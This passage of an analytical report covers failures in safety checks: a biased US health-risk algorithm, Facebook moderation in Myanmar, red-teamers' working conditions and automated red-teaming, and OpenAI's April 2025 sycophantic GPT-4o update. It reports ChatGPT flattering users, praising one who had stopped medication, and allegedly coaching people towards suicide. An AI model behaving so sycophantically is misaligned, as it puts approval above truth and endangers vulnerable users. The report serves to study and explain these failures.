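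The figure estimates who would be selected under a fairer rule. It does not measure how many people became sicker because they missed the programme, which would also depend on how much the programme helped those it accepted. But the comparison of patients with equal scores is direct evidence that the software ranked patients wrongly for its stated purpose, whatever the size of the medical harm.

A defender of the original rule could say that the programme was meant to save money, and that an organisation saves more by helping its most expensive patients. On that view Anna is the right choice, because she has a larger bill to reduce. This aim is coherent, but it differs from helping the people with the greatest medical needs, and an organisation that adopts it should say so. Engineers can't decide between the two aims by improving the predictions. In NASA's terms, the developers had verified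 that the product predicted costs, but had not validated that it found the patients who needed help.

### The test that would have revealed the bias

A simple technical test could have caught this harm. A developer or hospital could have taken patients with similar scores, divided them by race and compared how ill they were, which is essentially what Obermeyer and colleagues did. This requires medical records as well as bills, but no new AI technique.

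The hard part was knowing to make the comparison. Kroll and colleagues write that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy hid it. Testing the accuracy of cost predictions for each race would have reassured them. They needed someone who understood that a low medical bill can mean poor access to care, such as a doctor who treats uninsured patients or a researcher who studies health inequality. That person also needed a say in what the software should predict, because the developers made their main mistake in that choice, before anyone checked the software's accuracy.

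Staff at a US hospital using the software would have had trouble noticing the problem on their own. In Thailand, nurses saw each rejection on the screen and patients complained about the delays. In the US, every patient received a score. Brenda would probably never learn that the programme had passed her over, and a doctor seeing one low score at a time would have no obvious reason to suspect a pattern. Watching people work revealed the fault in the Thai clinics, but finding the American one required many patients' records.

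Replacing cost with a measure of health reduces the problem but may not remove it. A count of diagnosed illnesses also depends partly on access to care, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diseases. If Black patients were less likely to receive a diagnosis, the comparison by Obermeyer and colleagues would understate how much sicker they were. Blood tests can help, but only for patients who have had them. A fairer score can give Brenda a place in the programme, but she would still have to travel just as far to her clinic.

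Some evaluators now compare groups against a direct measure of disease. The review in Retinal Physician describes an independent study of eight approved eye-screening systems on 201,438 routine screening visits in north-east London. The study included enough patients from each ethnic group to detect differences in how well the systems found rare, sight-threatening disease. Results were largely consistent across ethnicity and deprivation, typically varying by less than 2% within each system. Because the researchers judged the systems against graded photographs of the eye, differences in past medical spending could not distort the comparison as they had in the American case.

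The same study found that the products would create very different amounts of work for human graders. Among visits where the patient had no visible retinopathy, one system raised a false alarm in 4.3% and another in 61.4%. If the English programme screened its 2.2 million patients a year with the best system, graders would have about 1.7 million fewer cases to examine, compared with only 572,000 fewer with the worst.

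The London study could assess only people who came to be screened. Attendance in England was high, at 82.7% in 2017–18. In the United States, fewer than two-thirds of adults with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, and attendance varies with insurance, ethnicity and income. An American study that used the same method could find equal accuracy for every group yet include few of the patients with the worst access to care.

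## Content moderators and red-teamers: working conditions behind safety checks

Specialists had to grade the pictures that Google's eye-screening tool could not, and Thailand had too few specialists. Social media companies and AI developers also rely on people to judge what software cannot. Content moderators decide which posts a platform should remove, and red-teamers try to draw harmful answers out of AI models. Both are data workers, people who label, review or provoke content, often for a contractor. A company that hires too few data workers, or ones who lack the right knowledge, will miss harm to others, and the work can also injure the workers themselves.

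### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. People had been spreading hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook for years. Facebook's rules prohibited such posts, but the company employed hardly anyone who could read them.

Steve Stecklow's Reuters investigation, *Why Facebook Is Losing the War on Hate Speech in Myanmar* (2018), reported that only two of Facebook's reviewers spoke Burmese in early 2015. By June 2018, a contractor in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people reviewing reports from Myanmar, roughly one for every 300,000 of the country's 18 million active users. Facebook had no staff in the country. Reuters found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims that were still online that August.

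Software could not make up for the shortage. Many people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a system that gives Burmese letters different numerical codes from Unicode, the international standard. A program built for Unicode reads Zawgyi text as nonsense, so it can miss an insult it would otherwise recognise. Facebook's translation tool turned a call to kill all "kalars", a slur for Muslims, into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". In 2017 Facebook began removing posts that contained the slur, but users complained that it also removed harmless posts, because the same letters occur in ordinary Burmese words such as the one for "chair".

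In May 2015, David Madden, a technology entrepreneur in Myanmar, warned staff at Facebook's California headquarters that the platform could play the part that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Facebook then added reviewers, but far too slowly for the growth in users. People inside the company knew about the danger, but its checks could not cover hate speech in Burmese.

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and called its response "slow and ineffective". The mission itself reported one post to Facebook four times. The post called a human rights defender a traitor and drew comments urging people to kill him. Each time, Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. It removed the post only weeks later, after the mission wrote to the company directly. Business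 for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Facebook had hired to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, reached a similar conclusion that autumn. Facebook publicly accepted that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

It is well established that Facebook missed hateful posts in Myanmar and that too few of its reviewers could read them, but nobody knows how many attacks those posts caused. The army organised the campaign against the Rohingya, and deadly violence against them had already broken out in 2012, when very few people in the country were online. The UN mission asked for an independent investigation of the link between the posts and the violence, and regretted that Facebook had not supplied figures on hate speech in Myanmar.

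By November 2018, Facebook had 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages. The company reported that its software had found 63% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018, up from 13% at the end of 2017. This percentage excludes posts that neither the software nor a user caught, so it is a poor measure of how much hate speech remained.

A lawsuit in Kenya makes similar allegations about Ethiopia. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, describes the killing of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, in November 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. His son and two other petitioners claim that the algorithms of Meta, Facebook's parent company, amplified hateful content during the Tigray war. The High Court in Nairobi has not yet ruled on this claim.

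### Moderators' injuries and lawsuits

Hiring more reviewers exposes more people to disturbing material. In 2018 Selena Scola, who had moderated Facebook posts for a contractor in California, sued the company, saying that the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle the case for 11,250 current and former moderators in four US states, an average of about $4,600 per person before legal fees. Each would receive at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could claim more. Facebook also promised better access to counselling and tools that mute videos or show them in black and white. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, and because it settled, no court tested the medical evidence.

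The largest claims since then come from Kenya, where the contractor Sama moderated Facebook posts from across Africa between 2019 and 2023. According to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, moderators said they had to watch horrific material eight hours a day for about $414 a month, and accused Sama of doing little to ensure they received counselling. Sama and Meta dispute this. According to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026), Sama said it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support. Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained practitioners on site.

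The main medical evidence became public in December 2024, when the *Guardian* and other outlets reported on assessments filed with the court. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Nairobi's Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former moderators. Everyone he assessed was a claimant who had volunteered, and people who feel ill are more likely to join a lawsuit about illness. But self-selection can explain only so much. About 260 moderators worked at the Nairobi office when Sama closed that part of its business. If the claimants all came from this group, and if everyone else was perfectly healthy, the share with PTSD would still be:

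140 ÷ 260 ≈ 54%

The rate of diagnoses is far above that in any ordinary workforce. The diagnoses alone do not establish the cause, since some moderators came from countries at war. Meta and Sama have also not yet had a chance to challenge the diagnoses at a full trial.

Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, began the first Kenyan case in 2022, alleging that Sama dismissed him for trying to form a union. Between 183 and 187 others, depending on the report, sued in March 2023. According to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*, they say Sama dismissed them and they were then blacklisted at Majorel, the contractor that took over the work. Settlement talks collapsed that October. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it did not operate in the country or employ the moderators directly. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024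 but refused to uphold an order suspending the dismissals.

More than two years after that decision, the claims remain undecided. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that the labour court postponed a ruling in February 2026. allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators* describes a later decision as a victory for the workers, but the order it reports only required a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. The group is seeking $1.6 billion. In August 2026 another 30 former moderators sued for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, as Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. The larger case was back in court on 19 October, and Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* notes that the allegations, which include forced labour and human trafficking, have not yet been established.

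Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) reports that Kenya's parliament approved amendments in August 2026 that make contractors such as Sama answer workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work. In practice this would free clients such as Meta from liability, even though the client often decides what moderators must look at. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, demanded compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

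### The comparison with red-teaming

Four researchers at Microsoft believe that AI companies are repeating the early history of content moderation. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024, revised January 2026), Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues compare red-teaming with moderation in those years, looking at whose values define harm, who does the work, and how it affects them. The essay reports no new data. It draws on earlier research, some of it their own, and they state that they used no information internal to Microsoft.

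Their argument about values starts with how companies choose what to look for. In the early days of social media, moderators followed a rule that amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down", and the people whose feelings counted were mostly engineers and other Silicon Valley employees. These employees underestimated the harms faced by women and by racial and sexual minorities. AI companies now look for much the same categories of content, such as hate speech, self-harm and child abuse, and again decide largely in private what belongs in each. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, but most of them came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the part of a technology company that enforces its content rules.

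The second comparison is about labour. Some red-teamers are salaried employees, who have job security but may be unable to refuse the task. Others are contractors, paid crowdworkers or volunteers. For an early project, Anthropic hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers, told them to "make the AI behave badly" and had them assess the answers. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at DEF CON, a hacking conference. Gillespie and colleagues see companies increasingly outsourcing red-teaming, often overseas, as social media companies did with moderation, and fear the same consequences for workers, including weaker legal protection and less secure jobs.

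Third, the work may injure the people who do it. To test a model's defences, a red-teamer may have to pretend to be a sex trafficker or a terrorist, plan what that person would ask, and then read the answer. Gillespie and colleagues expect red-teamers to feel guilt as well as distress, because they help to make the harmful material, whereas moderators see what someone else has made. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the harm people suffer from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates their own moral code.

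The comparison between content moderators and red-teamers is convincing about values, because companies face the same choice in both cases and make it mostly out of public view. It is weaker about psychological injury, because many moderators spend whole days watching real violence, while red-teamers usually work for shorter periods and often with text. Their rates of PTSD may therefore differ, so the claim that red-teamers suffer similar injuries needs evidence from red-teamers themselves.

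### What studies of red-teamers have found

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence from people employed in this work. In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. Several participants described moral injury, intrusive thoughts or constant alertness to danger. One said they were "scarring [their] brain for money". Another had immersed themselves in white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk. Zhang and colleagues concluded from such accounts that the better people were at making a model misbehave, the worse they could feel about themselves.

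The survey also measured how people were sleeping. The average rating was between "fair" and "good", and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours in a row with the material slept worse, with a correlation of 0.43. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in sleep that goes along with hours:

0.43² ≈ 0.18

About 18% of the variation in sleep was associated with working hours. This is a substantial link for a single working condition, but a one-off survey cannot rule out other explanations. For example, more demanding jobs may involve both longer hours and worse material.

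However, only nine of the survey respondents were red-teamers, and only four of those did no other work. Just one interviewee was purely a red-teamer. The study therefore cannot separate the effects of red-teaming from those of moderation. The red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with such content, while 61% of the whole sample spent 30 to 40. Zhang and colleagues also write that red-teamers underused professional support, because only five of the nine had used it. At the whole sample's rate of 72%, six or seven would have, so the finding depends on one or two people.

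Zhang and colleagues' sample probably understates the problems of outsourced workers, because they recruited through personal contacts and companies, and 78% of respondents were full-time employees. All of them had access to professional support, which puts them in a very different position from a moderator in Nairobi who disputes that counselling was available.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured people before and after a session. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's elite universities. For 45 minutes, participants tried to make chatbots such as ChatGPT express this prejudice. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. The researchers reported the effects as Cohen's *d*, which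 here is the average change divided by how much the change varied between people:

| Measure | Change after the session | Size of effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – |

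If the changes followed a bell curve, an effect of 1.08 would mean that about 86% of people became more distressed. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart and had begun to accept the insults.

Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Many felt that they were protecting others from prejudice. Nobody reported lasting distress, but Kim and colleagues measured distress only on the day. They also had no comparison group, so any difficult 45-minute task may have produced some of the same change. Measuring people before and after still gives better evidence of short-term distress than asking them to remember how they felt.

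In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) base their argument on comparisons with workers who face similar demands: actors who play disturbing roles, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. They did not study red-teamers themselves. They cite an experiment in which people showed physical signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a virtual learner, although they knew she was not real. The response was weaker but still present when the learner communicated only by text, which is close to a red-teamer's situation.

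Pendse and colleagues use these comparisons to suggest protections. Actors sometimes use a routine after a performance to separate themselves from the character, and red-teamers could use a different account or computer profile for their attacks. Managers could vary people's assignments and give them paid time to talk about the work together. These measures are cheap and sensible, but the argument for them is by analogy, and nobody has yet shown that they prevent injury among red-teamers.

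These publications are less independent than they look. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote the essay by Gillespie and colleagues, the AURA study and the paper by Pendse and colleagues, and the essay and the paper both cite AURA as evidence of harm. A separate team conducted the Korean study. Together, the publications give good reason to think that red-teaming can distress people, but they show very little about how many people it injures or for how long.

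### How working conditions could affect which harms are found

The best evidence that working conditions affect safety checks concerns who is recruited. In Myanmar, reviewers who could not read Burmese could not recognise hatred written in it. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people from a stereotyped group rated the same chatbot conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, and another study in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. In their own study, a private tutor had heard that parents in one area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked a chatbot to play such a parent talking to a friend after interviewing a Korean tutor. An engineer from an elite university might never have thought of this scene, but Kim and colleagues did not test this with a team of outsiders.

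A small calculation shows how much recruitment could matter. Suppose that 2% of outsiders would recognise a particular coded insult, but 40% of the people it targets would. If team members judge independently, the chance that at least one of them recognises it is one minus the chance that everybody misses it:

- 20 outsiders: 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%
- 40 outsiders: 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%
- 18 outsiders and 2 people from the targeted group: 1 − (0.98¹⁸ × 0.60²) ≈ 75%

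With these invented numbers, replacing two people helps more than doubling the team. But the two replacements would be reading insults about themselves, which is what distressed the Korean participants. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that a team should not consist only of White men, but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have a long-term effect.

Protecting people can narrow recruitment. Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, which was ethically right but may have excluded some of those who knew most about the prejudice. A less drastic protection is to warn people clearly and let them choose. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) describes design sessions on such warnings with 15 people who create tasks, 11 workers and three representatives of the platforms that connect them. The groups had different expectations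 of how to communicate risk, so a warning that satisfies a platform may not tell a worker what she needs to know.

The effect of outsourcing rests more on inference. When a client leaves, contractors lose staff and can lose their knowledge too. Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi in April 2026 after Meta ended a contract. In Barcelona, a contractor dismissed 2,062 moderators in 2025 for the same reason, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A Spanish union alleges that the dismissals were retaliation, since more than half of the workers had begun legal action over pay. If so, other workers will have learned not to complain.

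Pay and targets could also influence what workers report. Many participants in the AURA study felt pressure to work long hours because employers measured their time or the volume of content they reviewed. One said becoming "hardened" to harmful material can cloud a person's judgment. A tired reviewer with a quota could plausibly pass over ambiguous cases. But neither AURA nor the other studies compared the faults found by outsourced and permanent teams, or by rushed and unhurried ones.

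Secrecy agreements have a legitimate purpose, because publishing a successful attack on a model could help criminals repeat it. But they can also stop workers from describing their conditions or warning the public about a fault their employer has ignored. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) say in a research workshop proposal, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, that such agreements often make red-teaming opaque. Two of the proposers lead red-teaming at OpenAI and Microsoft, so the complaint comes partly from inside the industry. Red-teamers at one company may also be unable to tell those at another what to look for, much as hospitals with a Therac-25 were not told by its manufacturer about injuries elsewhere. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many faults have spread in this way, partly because of the secrecy. Gillespie and colleagues add that it is unclear how many of the problems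 red-teamers find are ever corrected.

### Would automation remove the problem?

If software can do the red-teaming, a company will not need to expose anyone to the material. Software can already do part of this work. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Ethan Perez and colleagues, 2022) showed that one model could write questions that drew tens of thousands of offensive replies from another. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Rob Mulla and colleagues, 2025) found that automated attempts to solve 30 security puzzles succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for manual attempts.

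A program could check those puzzles because each had a definite solution, but deciding whether a joke about a Korean graduate is demeaning requires a different kind of judgment. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that software can ever fully take over such judgments, since the topics are contentious and people's standards change. They also argue that partial automation could make the remaining workers less visible and draw money away from protecting them. They add that people are doing the work and bearing its effects now, even if it is eventually fully automated.

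Their last point is hard to dispute, but while it justifies protecting today's workers, it does not show that the job is permanent. Their doubt about full automation is a prediction, and language models have become much better at reading languages and context than Facebook's software was in Myanmar. A panel of models already does most of the grading for the AILuminate benchmark. But people wrote the policy that those models apply, so automation does not settle whose values count.

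Automation could also concentrate the harm. Suppose ten reviewers each read 1,000 answers a day, of which 50 are disturbing. If software clears 8,000 harmless answers, the remaining 2,000 still include all 500 disturbing ones. Two reviewers can read these, but each would see 250 disturbing answers a day instead of 50. If the software also handled the clearest cases of abuse, it would spare them much of this. One red-teamer in the AURA study found it easier to run prepared prompts, because they could tell themselves, "I didn't come up with this." The effect on reviewers depends on whether a company uses the time it saves to shorten their exposure or to employ fewer of them.

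## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users, April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people and encouraged their impulses. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

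AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means putting a person's approval ahead of the truth or that person's interests. OpenAI had no release test for it. Some of its expert testers felt something was wrong with the update, but the company released it because the other test results were good and the users who tried it liked it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is the most detailed account of the testing. In it, the company admits several mistakes, but it was writing about itself within a week of the event, and later reporting contradicts its account of what the testers had noticed.

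### What changed in training

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers and then improves it with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models (the Model Spec), and whether users like it.

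The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the candid answer wins:

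- candid: (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.4) = 0.76
- flattering: (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.63

If the main signal counts for only 60%, the candid answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72. Training will then make flattery more common, even though no engineer asked for it.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, adds that reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever reward is easiest to raise. He was inferring OpenAI's methods from outside, but the company's own teams reached a similar conclusion. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the teams found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

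### What the four checks measured

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on stored test questions about maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert hands-on testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it | Some testers said it felt slightly "off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether a malicious user could cause direct harm, plus answers to questions about suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
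| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who received the new version | Users seemed to like it |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose a handful of versions of the update with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then tried those on users.

These evaluations were mostly designed to test whether someone with bad intentions could get dangerous help. Sycophancy can harm users with no bad intentions, such as a person who asks whether to leave a job and gets only praise for the idea. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

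### Why approval can rise while users' interests suffer

Users rate an answer when they read it, usually before they know what will happen if they follow it. Suppose 1,000 people each rate one answer. Of these, 900 have asked an ordinary question and 100 have described a plan that would hurt them. The numbers are again invented:

| | Candid version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up from the 900 with ordinary questions | 720 | 738 |
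| Thumbs up from the 100 with harmful plans | 40 | 90 |
| Overall approval | 76% | 82.8% |
| People encouraged to carry out a harmful plan | 5 | 80 |

A manager who saw only the approval rate would choose the flattering version, which encourages 16 times as many people to hurt themselves. User approval is a proxy for benefit, as medical cost was a proxy for illness in the American algorithm.

Research had shown that people reward flattery. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, in which models trained on human preferences often favoured well-written answers that confirmed a user's misconception over accurate ones. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Users who click a thumbs-up button are judging answers to their own prompts.

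Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people. In a sample of conversations after August 2025, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. In a trial with 10,000 people, that rate would give:

10,000 × 0.0007 = 7 people

Even if the new version made all seven much worse, the average rating would barely move. The 0.07% figure does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the risk, citing studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking.

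### Two accounts of the warning

OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. It says it had to decide whether testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe a more specific warning about the version, which staff called HH. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

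The two accounts conflict unless OpenAI meant only that sycophancy was not on its testers' formal list. The newspaper's version is more specific and has several sources, though some spoke anonymously and all were recalling events after the update had embarrassed the company. In both accounts, some testers were uneasy before the launch and the company had no sycophancy test for releases. Employees were already working on such a test.

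Users complained as soon as they got the update. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery, and the next day began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, also had the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

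### Daily return as a measure of success

By April 2025, the share of users who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure inside OpenAI. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to HH. A company that depends on investors and subscriptions has a reason to prefer such a version. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", and a spokesperson said people return because ChatGPT is useful.

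People return to useful tools, but they also return to things they depend on, and visit counts do not show which is happening. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 others for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Loneliness may have led some of them to use ChatGPT more, so the study does not prove that heavy use harmed them, but it gives reason to doubt that frequent use is a sign of benefit.

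Lambert considers the update a mistake in training and evaluation, not a deliberate attempt to make ChatGPT flattering. He reports that leading people who train model behaviour at several companies were not thinking about user retention at all. His report is credible for the engineers who designed the rewards. But he was writing in May 2025, before the newspaper's findings, and the managers who chose between finished versions did have retention figures. The evidence supports the milder charge that OpenAI preferred a version partly because users came back to it, without finding out why they did.

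Georgetown Law also says that OpenAI had lost safety staff in the preceding year, and cites a Financial Times report that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. These are signs of production pressure, but nothing published connects them to the decision about HH.

### A missing test or a bad decision rule

Lambert favours the explanation that OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy. He argues that the company could not measure the signal that showed the model was strange, and that researchers with many good scores easily assume the scores cover everything. If that was the only fault, a sycophancy score would have prevented the release. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI had already instructed its models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, but was not verifying that they complied.

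In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's post of the same title, Willison (2025) instead identifies the company's "biggest miss" as letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its expert testers. On this reading, OpenAI had a check that worked, because people who talked to the model noticed the problem, but its decision rule gave their judgement too little weight.

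That rule has a reasonable defence. New models often feel odd, and testers can be wrong. Suppose five of every 100 updates are seriously flawed, and testers are uneasy about four of those five and 19 of the 95 sound ones. Their unease would then be justified in only four of 23 cases, or about 17%, and a company that cancelled every update its testers disliked would lose 19 sound updates to stop four flawed ones.

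Instead of launching or cancelling the update, OpenAI could have delayed it and investigated the testers' complaint. Public sets of test questions about sycophancy were available, and staff could have written others about personal decisions. The testers' description of the problem would have helped staff choose the questions, since a set built around factual misconceptions might have missed excessive praise. If the update was sound, a short delay would have done little harm.

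OpenAI's decision rule explains more of what went wrong than the missing sycophancy test does. The company did have evaluations for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to stop a release. If it had treated a sycophancy score the same way, it might have overruled a poor result there too. The missing test still mattered, because a poor score is harder to dismiss than a feeling, especially for managers who trust numbers.

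### New release rules and the problem of long conversations

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early
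- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

The first promise directly addresses the decision rule. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its corrections and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

The promise of sycophancy evaluations did not specify whether they would cover long conversations, where the danger may be greatest. The AILuminate benchmark's top grade allows violations in 0.1% of answers. If a person received 300 replies with that rate of failure, and each reply was independent of the others, the chance of at least one bad reply would be:

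1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Most people ask less dangerous questions than those in the benchmark, which lowers the risk. But each reply in a conversation can depend on earlier ones, so a chatbot that has agreed with a delusion may keep agreeing with it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that month, was less flattering and challenged delusions more often. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, compared the two models in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in such conversations more reliable. This exchange predates the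 models of 2026, so it does not show how well developers test them.

The commercial incentive also remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

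In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against the company. The Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and coached him towards suicide. According to Orlins, in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death.

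Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions* reports their central claim, that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. This claim concerns the original launch in May 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, the complaints allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch a day before Google presented a competing model.

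Some of the deaths happened long after OpenAI withdrew the April update. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026, and her parents allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after she died. If the allegations are true, the fault was in the model's general behaviour over many months, and a quick return to an earlier version could not have corrected it.

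Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Journalists looked for these cases, so the cases do not show how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway.

California has coordinated many of the suits in a single proceeding in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, written by lawyers for some of the plaintiffs, explains that the cases share questions of law and fact. The proceeding is still at an early stage. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. Plaintiffs filed more suits in October, including two over alleged psychosis that IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes. None of the coordinated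 cases appears to have reached a verdict.

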